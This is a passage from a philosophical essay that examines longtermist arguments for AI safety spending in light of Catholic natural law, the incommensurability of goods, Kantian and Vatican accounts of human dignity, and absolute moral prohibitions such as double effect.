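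Nobody has shown that this works, and Wygnański cites no survey or experiment in which believers make larger sacrifices for distant descendants than other people do. He acknowledges research that links religious affiliation with favouring one's own group, which he blames on fundamentalist forms of Christianity. Faith might also make people complacent. A former Catholic who read *Called to Share* replied that Christ has promised to return to a living humanity, so on Christian premises extinction cannot come first. Wygnański thinks trust in providence has to go together with responsibility, as it does for believers who look after their health. Some people do give money or change careers because of longtermist arguments, so it would be safer to say that these arguments motivate few people than that they motivate none.

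His proposal also fits awkwardly with the order of charity. He says that the core of the gospel is to love all humanity as we would our closest family. Aquinas taught that we should love everyone, but he did not think we should love everyone as much as our family. Even if a Christian can love the unborn, that doesn't settle how much of a budget should go to them when living people are hungry.

An impartialist can accept most of what Wygnański writes about motivation and still insist that future people count equally. Many people once felt little for slaves across an ocean, and they were wrong. Impartialists can also say that parents should usually put their own children first because parents know what their children need and are there to provide it. This explanation is close to Augustine's position and gives no reason to think that distant people's welfare is worth less.

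### Helping and harming

Partiality is most convincing when we are deciding whom to help. A father may pay for his daughter's schooling while other children have none, but he may not injure another child to improve her chances. Parfit thought that special relationships make no moral difference when we inflict grave harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later, and argues that the delay does not excuse the harm.

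Mogensen thinks Parfit goes too far. You may be permitted to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but if the one is your own child, the reasons against diverting it are much stronger. That seems right, but the example shows only that you have an extra reason not to kill your child, not that you may kill strangers more readily because they are distant. Mogensen also replies that large policy choices change who is born, so within a few centuries the people affected may owe their existence to the choice and, on some accounts, cannot be harmed by it. This reply matters for slow changes such as global warming, but it gives little defence to a company whose AI system kills people who would otherwise have gone on living.

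Aquinas's text supports this distinction. He ranks the people we should help in his articles on beneficence and almsgiving, but he discusses killing under justice, where innocent strangers are no less protected than anyone else. The order of charity may therefore excuse a donor who buys bednets instead of funding AI safety research, but it cannot excuse a developer who knowingly endangers strangers, whether they live abroad or in the next century. People who would never exist because of extinction are a harder case, although Riedener argues on Thomist grounds that the duty not to harm includes avoiding extinction.

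## Can human goods be added up and compared?

Any discount for distance, including Mogensen's floor of 1/500, assumes that there is an amount of good to discount. The new natural law theorists deny that there is. If they are right, nobody can say how much good a future of 10¹⁷ people would contain, so longtermists have no quantity to multiply by a probability. Applying the theory to longtermism is an inference from what Finnis and Grisez wrote.

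### Why Finnis finds no common scale

Finnis lists seven basic goods, though he doesn't insist on that exact number. He does insist that each is self-evidently worth having, and he thinks each can reasonably seem the most important when you concentrate on it. To a drowning man, play and scholarship are optional extras, but on an ordinary day he may think of life as only a precondition for the things that make it worthwhile. Because attention can shift in this way to any good on the list, Finnis concludes that the goods have no objective order of importance.

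People do rank goods for themselves. Finnis sees nothing wrong with a scholar putting knowledge first when she could have gone into famine relief. Her ranking reflects her temperament and opportunities. If she later gives up her career to nurse a sick husband, she changes her plan of life, but the relation between the goods of knowledge and life stays the same.

Utilitarians have often proposed pleasure as the common measure. Finnis replies with Robert Nozick's thought experiment of a machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. He thinks a sensible person would refuse, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. Without a common measure, he says, telling people to maximize the good is like telling them to add the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book. They could invent a conversion rate between square inches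 and ounces, but it would only be a convention.

Finnis allows cost-benefit analysis, within moral limits, once a person or society has settled on its aims. A health ministry may compare two vaccines by their cost per case prevented. But he thinks the government cannot calculate how to divide its budget between health and schools.

The argument from shifting attention is weaker than its conclusion, because the drowning man's attention would shift in the same way if all goods shared one scale and each became more urgent as he ran short of it.

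### Why "the greater good" is supposed to mean nothing before a choice

In *Against Consequentialism*, Grisez (1978) relied on a different argument, about how people choose. He had already set out its central steps in a short paper, *Choice and Consequentialism* (1977). He argued that people deliberate only when each option offers something that the others lack. If they could measure everything at stake on one scale, and one option came out ahead, the lesser option would offer nothing that the better one lacked, so nobody who knew this would have a reason to choose it. But a moral theory has to allow for people who knowingly choose wrongly. He concluded that consequentialists, who judge acts by the total good that results, can't hold both that we can measure the goods in advance and that we can knowingly choose less than we should.

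Grisez concludes that "greater good" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses. In *Christian Moral Principles*, he imagines parents deciding whether to spend Thanksgiving morning over a leisurely family breakfast or at a special liturgy. Comparing the benefits will not settle the question. By choosing, they make one of these goods more important in their own lives, and they may afterwards say it was the greater good all along.

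Grisez accepts the phrase in two kinds of case. One option may provide everything the other does and something more, or two options may serve the same fixed goal but one requires giving up more. Neither comparison shows that an act is right, and he points out that people can pursue even genocide efficiently.

Grisez's argument has trouble with ordinary selfishness. A man who buys a second car may know that bednets would do more good overall. Grisez can explain this, because he thinks that what is morally worse may still be better for a person's self-fulfilment, and that no scale covers both. He says consequentialists can't give the same explanation, because they put every good, including the man's own, on one scale. But the man can agree that the car does less good in total and still care more about his own share. When Robert McKim and Peter Simpson challenged the argument in 1988, Grisez,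 Boyle and Finnis conceded that people sometimes follow emotion against reason and so choose what is truly the lesser good. They held that nobody needs a consequentialist calculation to see that people should follow reason. That may be so, but the selfish man is still a counterexample, since he may have chosen the car through calm reasoning.

### The Catholics who weigh goods anyway

Grisez wrote the first version of *Against Consequentialism* for a book of essays responding to the Jesuit theologian Richard McCormick, according to Catholic Bridge's *Moral Absolutes vs. Utilitarianism/Consequentialism/Proportionalism*. McCormick was a proportionalist, someone who holds that one should choose the course of action that promises the greater proportion of good over evil (EWTN, *Making Good Moral Choices*). Finnis also argued against proportionalism in *Fundamentals of Ethics* (1983). The dispute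 was about which of the church's moral rules have exceptions and did not concern the far future.

McCormick admitted that there is no ready-made scale for comparing goods but thought that people compare them regardless. A country that goes to war for its freedom, for example, is willing to sacrifice lives for liberty. "Somehow or other, in fear and trembling, we commensurate," he wrote. Grisez answers that people make this comparison in the choice itself, which is too late for it to guide them, and that looking for a reason after choosing is rationalizing.

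McCormick also observed that the traditional doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harmful side effects, requires a proportionate reason, and he asked how anyone could apply it if weighing is impossible. Grisez replies that moral norms such as fairness determine whether a reason is proportionate. A doctor who gives patients a harsh treatment that he would never approve for his own family lacks a proportionate reason, because he is being partial.

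This works well for the doctor, but fairness is less useful as a guide when the same people bear the harm and receive the protection. Suppose a government delays a medical AI system to test it for dangerous behaviour. Everyone waits longer for new treatments but is also safer. The ministers can ask what delay they would accept for their own families, but to answer they must weigh the risk of waiting against the risk from the system. McCormick was surely right that people make such comparisons, even if he never explained how.

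John Paul II rejected proportionalism in the encyclical *Veritatis splendor* (1993). He objected to the claim that good consequences can justify any kind of act. He didn't rule out comparing the consequences of two permissible acts, and a choice between bednets and AI safety research is usually a choice between permissible acts.

### What expected value requires

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that underlies much of the case for expected-value reasoning. If a person's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, there is a numerical scale on which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. One condition is completeness, which means that for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A numerical scale requires completeness because, for any two numbers, either one is larger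 or they are equal.

Philosophers use a small-improvement test to show that completeness can fail. Imagine that a town has a bequest large enough for a clinic or an observatory, and the councillors judge neither to be better. A shopkeeper then offers to give the clinic an extra box of bandages. If the two projects had been equally good, the bandages would make the clinic better. But few councillors would think that a box of bandages settles the matter. So the clinic was not better than the observatory, worse than it, or equal to it.

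In practice, ignorance and incommensurability call for different responses. If one project really is better and the councillors just can't tell which, they can estimate the probability that each is better and carry on calculating. They can do this even if, as a contributor to an August 2024 exchange in the University at Buffalo's *Interdisciplinary Activities* suggested on behalf of the natural lawyers, goods are commensurable but the judgements are so difficult that we might as well be without a scale.

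The test also applies only to *small* improvements. If the clinic would save a million lives, nearly everyone would build it instead of the observatory. This makes the test harder to use against longtermists, who claim that the difference between their options is enormous.

Natural lawyers disagree about how far goods can be compared. Shea (2022), in *Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics*, argues that goods can lack a common unit of measurement and still have an order of importance, two ideas that Finnis and Grisez do not separate. He says that all natural lawyers deny the common unit, but that those closer to Aquinas usually accept an order and only the new school rejects it. He imagines someone with a sudden, life-threatening illness who must choose between dinner with a friend and going to hospital. Health plainly matters more here, and not just because the patient thinks so. Shea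 claims only that some such comparisons hold, other things being equal.

A strict defender of the new theory can agree that the patient should go to hospital but must give a different reason. The legal scholar R. George Wright raised this difficulty with Robert George, another member of the school, asking whether anyone has a conclusive moral reason to stop drinking coffee for pleasure in order to rescue somebody. According to *Ethics Without God?*, George answers that respect for incommensurable goods generates moral principles that guide the choice. The coffee drinker would presumably want to be rescued too, so fairness requires him to attempt the rescue. It is less clear how fairness applies to the patient, who is choosing only for himself.

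The philosopher Ruth Chang, from whom Shea takes his distinction, offers a way to compare the clinic and the observatory after all. She adds a fourth relation, parity, to better, worse and equal. In her best-known example, Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. Neither is more creative, and a slightly greater Mozart would not beat Michelangelo. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor whom she calls Talentlessi. If Talentlessi improved by tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, it would be odd for one tiny step to make comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. (Some philosophers distrust the argument because it resembles the old puzzle about taking grains of sand from a heap one at a time.)

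Parity doesn't restore the single scale, because it is a fourth relation, and a number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. But if Chang is right, goods can be compared without such a scale, and we can still choose between them when the difference is big enough.

### Lives against lives

Longtermists usually compare lives with lives. The 10¹⁷ in Riedener's example is a number of people, and Greaves and MacAskill compare AI safety with bednets in lives per $100. Such comparisons don't require converting knowledge into friendship, because three drowning children are things of the same kind, unlike a page, a number and a book.

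The new natural lawyers answer that two instances of the *same* good can also be incommensurable. Grisez, Finnis and Boyle give the example of a holiday at the beach and a holiday in the mountains, each with an appeal the other lacks. Similarly, one person's life does not replace another's. On Grisez's account, one good is greater than another when it achieves everything the other does and more, so the number of people saved would matter only when one group includes the other. Saving Ann and Ben is better in this sense than saving Ann alone, but not better than saving Carl, since the first rescue does not save him.

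It is hard to believe that human goods can't be added up and compared when a coastguard's boat can reach either a rock with five people on it or a rock with one. The Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1967 that a doctor who gives a scarce drug to one patient, when it could have saved five others, need not wrong any of the five. She may be right, but most of us would still want to replace a coastguard who went to the smaller group as often as to the larger. Choosing between a beach holiday and a mountain holiday is different, because the two attract us in different ways, whereas the coastguard knows nothing that distinguishes the people on the rocks.

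Natural lawyers can explain the coastguard's duty by appealing to fairness instead of adding up goods. If the six people had agreed on a rule before knowing who would be on which rock, sending the boat to the larger group would have given each a five-in-six chance of rescue, while sending it to the smaller group would have given each a one-in-six chance. This seems to me the best fix available, but it still makes the duty depend on how many people are in each group.

 

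A regulator could use the same reasoning to prefer a rule that protects a million people over one that protects a thousand. But almost all of Riedener's total consists of people who will exist only if humanity survives, and it is doubtful whether the reasoning extends to them.

Some AI safety measures can be justified without weighing one person's good against another's. If a company can remove a small chance of killing everyone without making anyone worse off, each person is safer. The difficulty begins when the money for a safety measure comes out of a malaria budget, because some children will then die who would otherwise have lived.

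Counting lives is also not enough when an AI catastrophe would leave a large population living badly. To compare a future with much knowledge and little friendship to one with much friendship and little knowledge, longtermists need a scale for the goods within each life, and Finnis's objection to such a scale applies fully. The objection has less force when they judge the permanent tyrannies they fear most, because the subjects would lose both friendship and knowledge, and often their lives.

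### The common good is not a total

Catholics have another reason to distrust totals of human goods. The Second Vatican Council described the common good as the social conditions that allow groups and individuals to reach their fulfilment. A town's peace is one such condition, which its residents share without dividing it up. Leo XIV continues this teaching in *Magnifica Humanitas* when he says that the common good is more than a sum.

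Miller (2021), in *80,000 Hours for the Common Good*, applies this idea to effective altruism. He is a friendly critic who thinks followers of Aquinas should welcome the movement's generosity and its concern for the long-term future. Aquinas cared about effectiveness too. He saw nothing praiseworthy in lavishing alms on people who already have enough, because the same money could meet someone else's basic needs.

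Miller objects to aggregation in effective altruism generally, not just in longtermism. For a Thomist, happiness means reaching an end, so one can't add up people's happiness the way one adds up their weight. For Miller, society is an ordered whole with a good of its own, and calling that good the total of individual happiness is as absurd as calling an organism's good the total of its organs' goods.

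He considers a reply based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if individual good and the common good both obey the rules of expected-value theory, and whatever is better for everyone is better overall, then the common good is a weighted sum of individual goods. The philosopher Jacob Nebel defends a version that works even if nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. Each person's welfare has its own conversion factor, much as a formula could relate a university's endowment to its age and selectivity without putting age and selectivity on the same scale.

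Miller answers that Nebel's factors still depend on a quantitative ranking of outcomes for each individual, which Thomists reject. Thomists could weight people by their contribution to the common good, as Miller thinks Aquinas does when discussing alms. But swapping two people's fortunes would then change how good the outcome is, and effective altruists hold that it should not.

That alternative gives more weight to people who contribute more, which is hard to reconcile with the preferential option for the poor. An impartial total fits that principle better. Even if the common good is not a sum, the number of deaths may still matter to it. *80,000 Hours for the Common Good* itself concedes that a common good presupposes the good of individuals. Extinction would end every human community, and we can recognize that as a loss without adding anything up. This does not settle how much to spend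 on making extinction slightly less likely.

Miller advises using effective altruists' measures where the order of society is not at stake, as in a choice between two health charities working abroad. He is warier of gifts that affect political power, such as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's grants for running American elections. By that test, Thomists could use these measures to choose between technical AI safety projects, but not to decide who should control the most powerful AI systems.

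### Calculating with an incomplete ranking

Decision theorists have shown that a person can reject completeness, the condition that any two options can be compared, and still make some use of expected value. Robert Aumann, who thought completeness the most questionable of the standard conditions, developed a theory without it in 1962. A later version by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) uses a set of value scales instead of one. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every scale. If the scales rank two options differently, neither is better, and a small improvement to one of them need not change that.

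The usual objection to holding that some goods can't be compared is that it lets a person make a series of trades that leaves her worse off. A town that can't rank a clinic against an observatory might swap its plan for a clinic with extra bandages for the observatory, then swap the observatory for a clinic without them. Neither swap looks like a mistake, but the town has lost the bandages and gained nothing. It can protect itself by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. Its decisions then depend partly on its past choices. That would hardly trouble Finnis, who thinks commitments properly settle many choices between options that can't be ranked on a common scale.

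Suppose the government with $100 million uses scales that differ only in the weight *w* they give to people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Bednets save 25,000 lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions and their lowest population estimate, the expected value of AI safety is 10,000 lives among people alive at the time, plus 100 million × *w* for future people. The two options are equal when *w* is 0.00015. If the government regards both *w* = 0 and *w* = 1 as reasonable, it cannot rank the options and may fund either.

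This counts against strong longtermists' claim about duty, but it doesn't give their critics grounds to call AI safety spending wrong. If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, AI safety saves more living people than bednets do and is better on every scale. Grisez would still object that the government is adding up the lives of different people. But to reject the result, he would need a fairness-based reason to protect the 25,000 and leave the larger number at risk.

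## Is human dignity a value to be weighed or a limit on weighing?

Someone who thinks that health, knowledge and friendship can be measured on one scale may still refuse to put people on it, because a person has dignity, not a price. The best-known statements of that idea come from the philosopher Immanuel Kant and, more recently, from the Vatican. Neither discusses longtermism or the ranking of causes, so the objection to them is an inference from what Kant and the Vatican wrote about persons in general.

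### Price and dignity

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), says that a thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, as a new saw can replace a carpenter's broken one. A thing that has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price, and wit has what he calls an affective price, because we enjoy it without needing it. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity.

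Kant adds that dignity cannot be brought into "computation or comparison" with price. The sentence, which opponents of cost-benefit analysis often quote, is about the worth of a morally good character, such as that of someone who keeps promises on principle. It rules out only comparisons between dignity and price, so it leaves open whether five people may count for more than one.

Kant's practical rule is to treat humanity, in yourself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. A lying promise breaks this rule because the person deceived could not share the liar's aim. Kant calls the rule a "limiting condition" on everyone's freedom of action. He also asks us to make other people's ends our own as far as we can.

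*Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration by the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith that Pope Francis approved, gives the fullest Catholic account of human dignity. It begins by affirming that every person has "an infinite dignity" in all circumstances, and that reason alone can recognise this. It adds the Christian belief that God made people in his image, became human in Christ and calls them to be with him for ever.

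The declaration distinguishes four senses of dignity. Ontological dignity belongs to people simply because they exist and God loves them, and nobody can lose it. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so a torturer can lose it. Social dignity concerns people's living conditions, and extreme poverty makes those conditions unworthy of a human being. Existential dignity concerns how people experience their lives, and illness or addiction can damage it even when someone has everything they need to live. Leo XIV takes up this account in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

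John Paul II called human dignity "infinite" at a meeting with disabled people, meaning that it goes beyond appearances and the particular facts of anyone's life. Some Jewish writers use the word more literally. Spitzer, writing about the care of dying Jewish patients, argues that even the smallest part of a life has infinite value, because a small part of infinity is still infinity.

### How lives get numbers

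People who set priorities for AI safety put numbers on lives in several ways. One is the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people pay for small gains in safety. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A regulator can use this figure to compare the cost of a safety rule for AI companies with the deaths it should prevent.

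Charities more often calculate the cost per life saved, such as the $4,000 for bednets. Effective altruists compare whole causes by scoring their scale (how much good solving the problem would do), tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little others already spend). Suppose that solving a problem completely would save a million lives, the world spends $10 million a year on it, and doubling that budget would solve 5% of it. The extra $10 million would then save 50,000 lives, at $200 each.

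The objection is that dignity has become one input among others, and the person a unit of benefit that enough money or enough other units can outweigh. Immanuel Jakobovits, a former British chief rabbi, made a similar complaint about medicine. According to Jewish Post's *Rabbi Lord Immanuel Jakobovits Speaks at Conference on Medical Ethics*, he said that preserving a human life "should never be an issue of economics".

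The 100,000 people in the example are paying for a small increase in safety, as people do when they buy better brakes. Part of the complaint rests on mistaking this for an offer to sell their lives for $10 million, which most would refuse. A critic can accept this correction and still ask what place a being without an equivalent has in a sum, and the answer depends on what dignity is supposed to be.

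### The arithmetic of infinite worth

If each death is literally an infinite loss, two deaths are no worse than one, because twice infinity is still infinity. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero also leaves it infinite.

Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance, and the third a one in 100 million chance. The doctor should obviously choose the third. Yet if death is assigned infinite negative value, all three medicines have an expected value of minus infinity, which ties them with each other and with doing nothing.

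In the same way, a plan that cut the risk of AI catastrophe from 10% to 1% would be no better than one that raised it to 50%. Funding AI safety would no longer be better than buying bednets, which a critic of longtermism might welcome, but buying bednets would also be no better than buying lottery tickets, since a ticket gives some chance of paying for a net that saves a life.

Spitzer's remark makes good sense as a warning to doctors not to write off a patient who has only weeks to live. Taken as arithmetic, though, it implies that a treatment that adds an hour is as valuable as one that adds fifty years. *A Window on Life*, an essay on the Jewish website Chabad.org, appeals to infinite value to explain why a threatened community may not give up one member to save the rest. Whatever the ruling's merits, infinite value is a poor explanation for it, because if losing one person is exactly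 as bad as losing a thousand, there is no reason to forbid either choice.

An infinite value need not be a literal quantity. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney uses infinite values to represent absolute duties but points out that a Kantian's reason for refusing to lie isn't that lies are infinitely bad. The infinite value only represents duty's priority over self-interest. John Paul II's use of "infinite" to describe the dignity of disabled people has even less to do with quantity.

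### Absolute priority and small risks

A more careful version of the idea gives life absolute priority over other values without giving it infinite value. Martin Smith does this by scoring each outcome with two numbers, one for deaths and one for lesser harms such as headaches. The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. One death scores (−1, 0), two deaths score (−2, 0) and a million headaches score (0, −1,000,000). On this scoring, no number of headaches outweighs a death, two deaths are worse than one, and the doctor must choose the third medicine.

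This version helps longtermists more than their critics, because it still adds up lives in the first column. If people who are never born count as lives lost, Riedener's billion expected lives outrank all the world's music, schooling and comfort, as well as any smaller number of lives.

Absolute priority also forbids ordinary acts of kindness. In another of Smith's examples, a friend has a headache and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. If the drive has a one-in-100-million chance of killing somebody, its first number is slightly below zero, and you must stay at home. By the same rule, nobody could release an AI tutor that would teach a million children to read if it added any net risk of death.

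A religious critic may prefer to speak of a forbidden act, such as killing an innocent person, rather than a supremely valuable thing. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise the problem of risk as an objection to such rules. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three possible answers and finds difficulties with each.

Absolutists could forbid every act that might break a rule. But no trial makes guilt certain, so a rule against punishing the innocent would then forbid all punishment. They could forbid only acts they are certain would break the rule, but then it would almost never apply. Or they could forbid an act only when the probability that it breaks the rule is above some threshold.

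The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains Jackson and Smith's argument against thresholds. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You may shoot a murderer but not someone unaware of the danger. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of innocence, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either skier, considered alone, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so you may not shoot both.

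Some philosophers reply that the threshold should apply to the risk each person bears and not to the total. Huemer objects that it would then be better to expose many people to a risk just below the limit than one person to a risk just above it. The objection is especially serious for AI. With a limit of 0.1% per person, a company could expose all eight billion people alive to a risk slightly below that, for an expected loss of nearly eight million lives. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the risk of AI catastrophe this century is only 0.1%, the same as this limit.

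Thresholds also look arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive one from the principle that you should not choose an option if another gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of moral success, and a better chance for some level. In his example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. He shows that you should paint if there is at least a 50% chance that you promised. That is reasonable for a half-remembered promise, but the principle alone would not rule out taking a 49% risk of killing a stranger.

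Catholics can also answer this objection with the doctrine of double effect. If the absolute rule forbids only intentional killing, it doesn't apply to a driver on the way to the pharmacy. Huemer replies that this doesn't help when you intend to harm somebody who may be innocent, as a judge does in punishing a prisoner. The doctrine also puts most AI risk outside the absolute rule, since few developers intend a catastrophe. They may then risk one as a side effect only if they have a proportionate reason, which McCormick thought nobody could judge without weighing.

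The most practical repair is to ignore negligible risks. *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* offers a notion of "morally insignificant risk" so that Kantians can accept material benefits that slightly endanger people. Martin Smith illustrates the idea with a threshold of one in 50 million, which allows the drive to the pharmacy. A 0.1% risk of AI catastrophe is 50,000 times as large. On this view, a company could not justify adding to that risk by promising cheaper software, though it could still point to lives its medical systems would save.

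### A limit that leaves the budget open

Kant's "limiting condition" suggests that dignity is a restriction on what people may do to one another, not a quantity. Many of the violations that the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith lists fit this reading, because a larger benefit to others doesn't make them acceptable. These include torture, slavery, the death penalty and working conditions that treat people as "mere tools for profit".

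This seems the best of the three readings, but it doesn't settle how a government should spend its $100 million. If the government chooses AI safety over bednets, some children will die of malaria, but the government hasn't used them as means, because its plan would work just as well if they were healthy. A hospital that secretly tested a dangerous medical AI on its patients would be using them as means, because the test requires patients and depends on their not knowing about it.

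The declaration also says that extreme poverty denies people's dignity and that everyone shares responsibility for it, in varying degrees. Kant's duty to adopt other people's ends also supports helping the poor. So dignity gives the children a claim to help. But it gives the same claim to everyone whom an AI catastrophe would kill, and the money can't pay for both.

Hospitals and relief agencies regularly face this difficulty. A Catholic hospital with ten ventilators and thirty patients who need one has to choose, and doctors usually consider who is likely to survive with treatment. A religious charity with food for a thousand people tries to feed a thousand, and would be wrong to feed two hundred lavishly. These institutions believe in human dignity and still count how many people they can help. Their practice doesn't prove that counting is right, but a critic who condemns all counting has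 to say what they should do instead.

Jakobovits's rule works better for a doctor treating a patient than for a government setting a budget. A patient needs a doctor who isn't working out whether treating her is worth the money, but somebody has to decide how many doctors to employ. Even a government that refuses to put a price on life implicitly sets one through its spending. Suppose it spends $5 million on a railway barrier that will save one life and turns down a vaccine programme that would save a life for every $100,000. It has treated some lives as worth fifty times as much as others, and it could have saved 49 more people with the same money.

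### What the objection still forbids

Once rationing is allowed, the objection can no longer rule out using cost per life saved or comparing causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, though it can still rule out some ways of calculating them.

Valuing lives by what people would pay for safety lets wealth decide what a life is worth, because poor people can pay less. If a banker would pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death and a farm worker could pay only $1, the method values the banker's life at $10 million and the farm worker's at $100,000. An AI company that used these figures to decide where to test a dangerous system would choose the poorest country. A regulator can avoid this by using one figure for everybody.

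Dignity also rules out grading people by their usefulness to the future. If only far-future effects mattered, it might be better to rescue a chip designer than a cleaner, because the designer is more likely to influence how AI develops. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith insists that dignity does not depend on anyone's gifts or abilities. Hospitals sometimes vaccinate nurses first in an epidemic, but they do so because nurses are needed to treat everybody else. A general ranking of people by their expected influence on the next million years is much harder to defend.

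The objection doesn't justify caring less about future people. The declaration quotes Francis as saying that human beings have "the same inviolable dignity in every age of history", so a person killed by an AI system in 2200 will have as much dignity as anyone alive now. But ontological dignity belongs to people who exist, so an appeal to dignity, like an appeal to need, doesn't cover people who are never born.

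The objection is strongest against people who create risks for others. Imagine an AI system that would save 100 million living people from disease but has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion. The expected loss is 80 million lives, so expected-value reasoning that counts only people now alive favors taking the risk. A longtermist would not release the system, because the same 1% chance also threatens all later generations.

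A critic who appeals to dignity will ask what the company can say to each person it endangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Traffic can meet this test, since most people endangered by other people's cars also benefit from cars. The AI system would reduce the average person's risk of dying by 1.25% and add a risk of 1%, so the average person gains slightly. But a healthy woman of twenty might gain almost nothing and still bear the full 1%. The company has not asked for her consent, and the 20 million lives saved on balance give her no reason to accept that risk.

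## Which measures against AI catastrophe would absolute moral prohibitions rule out?

Absolute prohibitions, such as the ban on killing the innocent, hold no matter how many people would benefit from breaking them. Christians usually trace the idea to Paul's letter to the Romans (3:8), which condemns doing evil so that good may come of it. Paul, Aquinas and John Paul II did not write about longtermism, so applying their prohibitions to it is an inference. The Thomist paper *80,000 Hours for the Common Good* does raise Paul's principle directly against effective altruism.

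The principle matters here because expected-value reasoning seems to permit murder when the stakes are high enough. If extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, as in Riedener's example, an act that makes it less likely by one in 100 billion saves a million lives in expectation. On those figures alone, murdering half a million people to achieve that reduction would be justified. A reduction of 10⁻¹⁷ would be enough to offset a single murder, and nobody can measure a probability that small, so a person who reasons like this could justify almost anything. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* makes a similar charge against people who fear extinction from AI, though it acknowledges that their best-known figures have condemned violence.

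### Doing evil that good may come

Aquinas writes that it is "in no way lawful to slay the innocent". He allows the state to execute criminals because their crimes damage the common good, whereas innocent people preserve it. This reason is too weak to support an absolute rule, because the common good seems to count in favour of killing one innocent engineer if that would save the whole community. But Aquinas also says that we should love the nature God made in everyone, a reason that doesn't depend on results.

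Elsewhere he considers people who want to kill themselves because they fear they will later consent to a sin. He says they may not do evil to avoid evil, especially when the evil they want to avoid is uncertain. Somebody who commits a murder to make extinction very slightly less likely is also doing a certain evil to avoid an uncertain one.

John Paul II gives a more general defence in *Veritatis Splendor*. He says the morality of an act depends first on its "object", which is what the person chooses to do rather than what she hopes to gain by it. Someone who robs a shop to feed the poor has a good intention but still chooses robbery. Good intentions and consequences can make an evil act less grave, but they can't make it right. He repeats the Second Vatican Council's list of such acts, which includes genocide, torture, slavery, deportation and arbitrary imprisonment.

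He also argues that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act, and that such debatable calculations can't be the basis of an absolute obligation. This is a good objection to a calculation that depends on a probability of 10⁻¹⁷, but it can't apply to all calculation, since Aquinas himself requires defensive force to be proportionate.

Absolute prohibitions forbid acts but never require them. Aquinas, for example, forbids every lie but doesn't require people to always tell the truth, because they can stay silent. This keeps the prohibitions from conflicting, since a person can refrain from lying, murder and torture all at once. A duty to prevent extinction requires action, so on this view people must fulfil it by permissible means.

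### When causing a death is not murder

The doctrine of double effect explains how a person may knowingly cause a death without breaking the prohibition. It grew out of Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, in which he says that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives four conditions that Joseph Mangan set out in 1949. A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die, has to meet all of them:

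1. The act itself must be good or at least morally indifferent. Destroying an arms factory in a just war may qualify, but torturing a prisoner does not.
2. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The pilot would be pleased to learn that the civilians had left.
3. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. A terror bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale fails this condition, even if he regrets their deaths and kills no more people than the other pilot.
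4. There must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect. Destroying a factory that makes buttons for uniforms would not justify killing hundreds of people next door.

The encyclopedia adds that the person should try to minimize the harm. Michael Walzer, a theorist of just war, thinks soldiers must accept some extra danger to themselves to do so.

Aquinas also holds that private people may defend themselves with moderate force but may not intend to kill the attacker. He allows only those with public authority to intend to kill, and only for the common good.

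### Bans and surveillance

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. A state that punishes people for breaking a published law is using lawful coercion, which Catholic tradition permits. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* even calls legitimate defence a grave duty for those responsible for other people's lives. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Such breadth may be a good reason to vote against the bill, but it would not make the bill intrinsically evil.

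A ban could also lead to deaths by delaying medical progress. One reader of a 2023 proposal for such a ban argued that, for people who think only advanced AI can stop ageing, a 30-year ban would amount to mass manslaughter or even murder, with 1.9 to 3.8 billion victims. Under the doctrine of double effect it would not be murder, because the deaths would be neither the ban's purpose nor the means of achieving it. But legislators would still need a proportionate reason for accepting those deaths. Even the lower figure is about 24% of the eight billion people now alive. If AI would end ageing immediately and the ban would remove all risk of extinction, that risk would therefore have to be about 24% for the ban to prevent as many expected deaths among people now alive as it caused. Anyone who expects less from medical AI can support a ban at a much lower risk of extinction.

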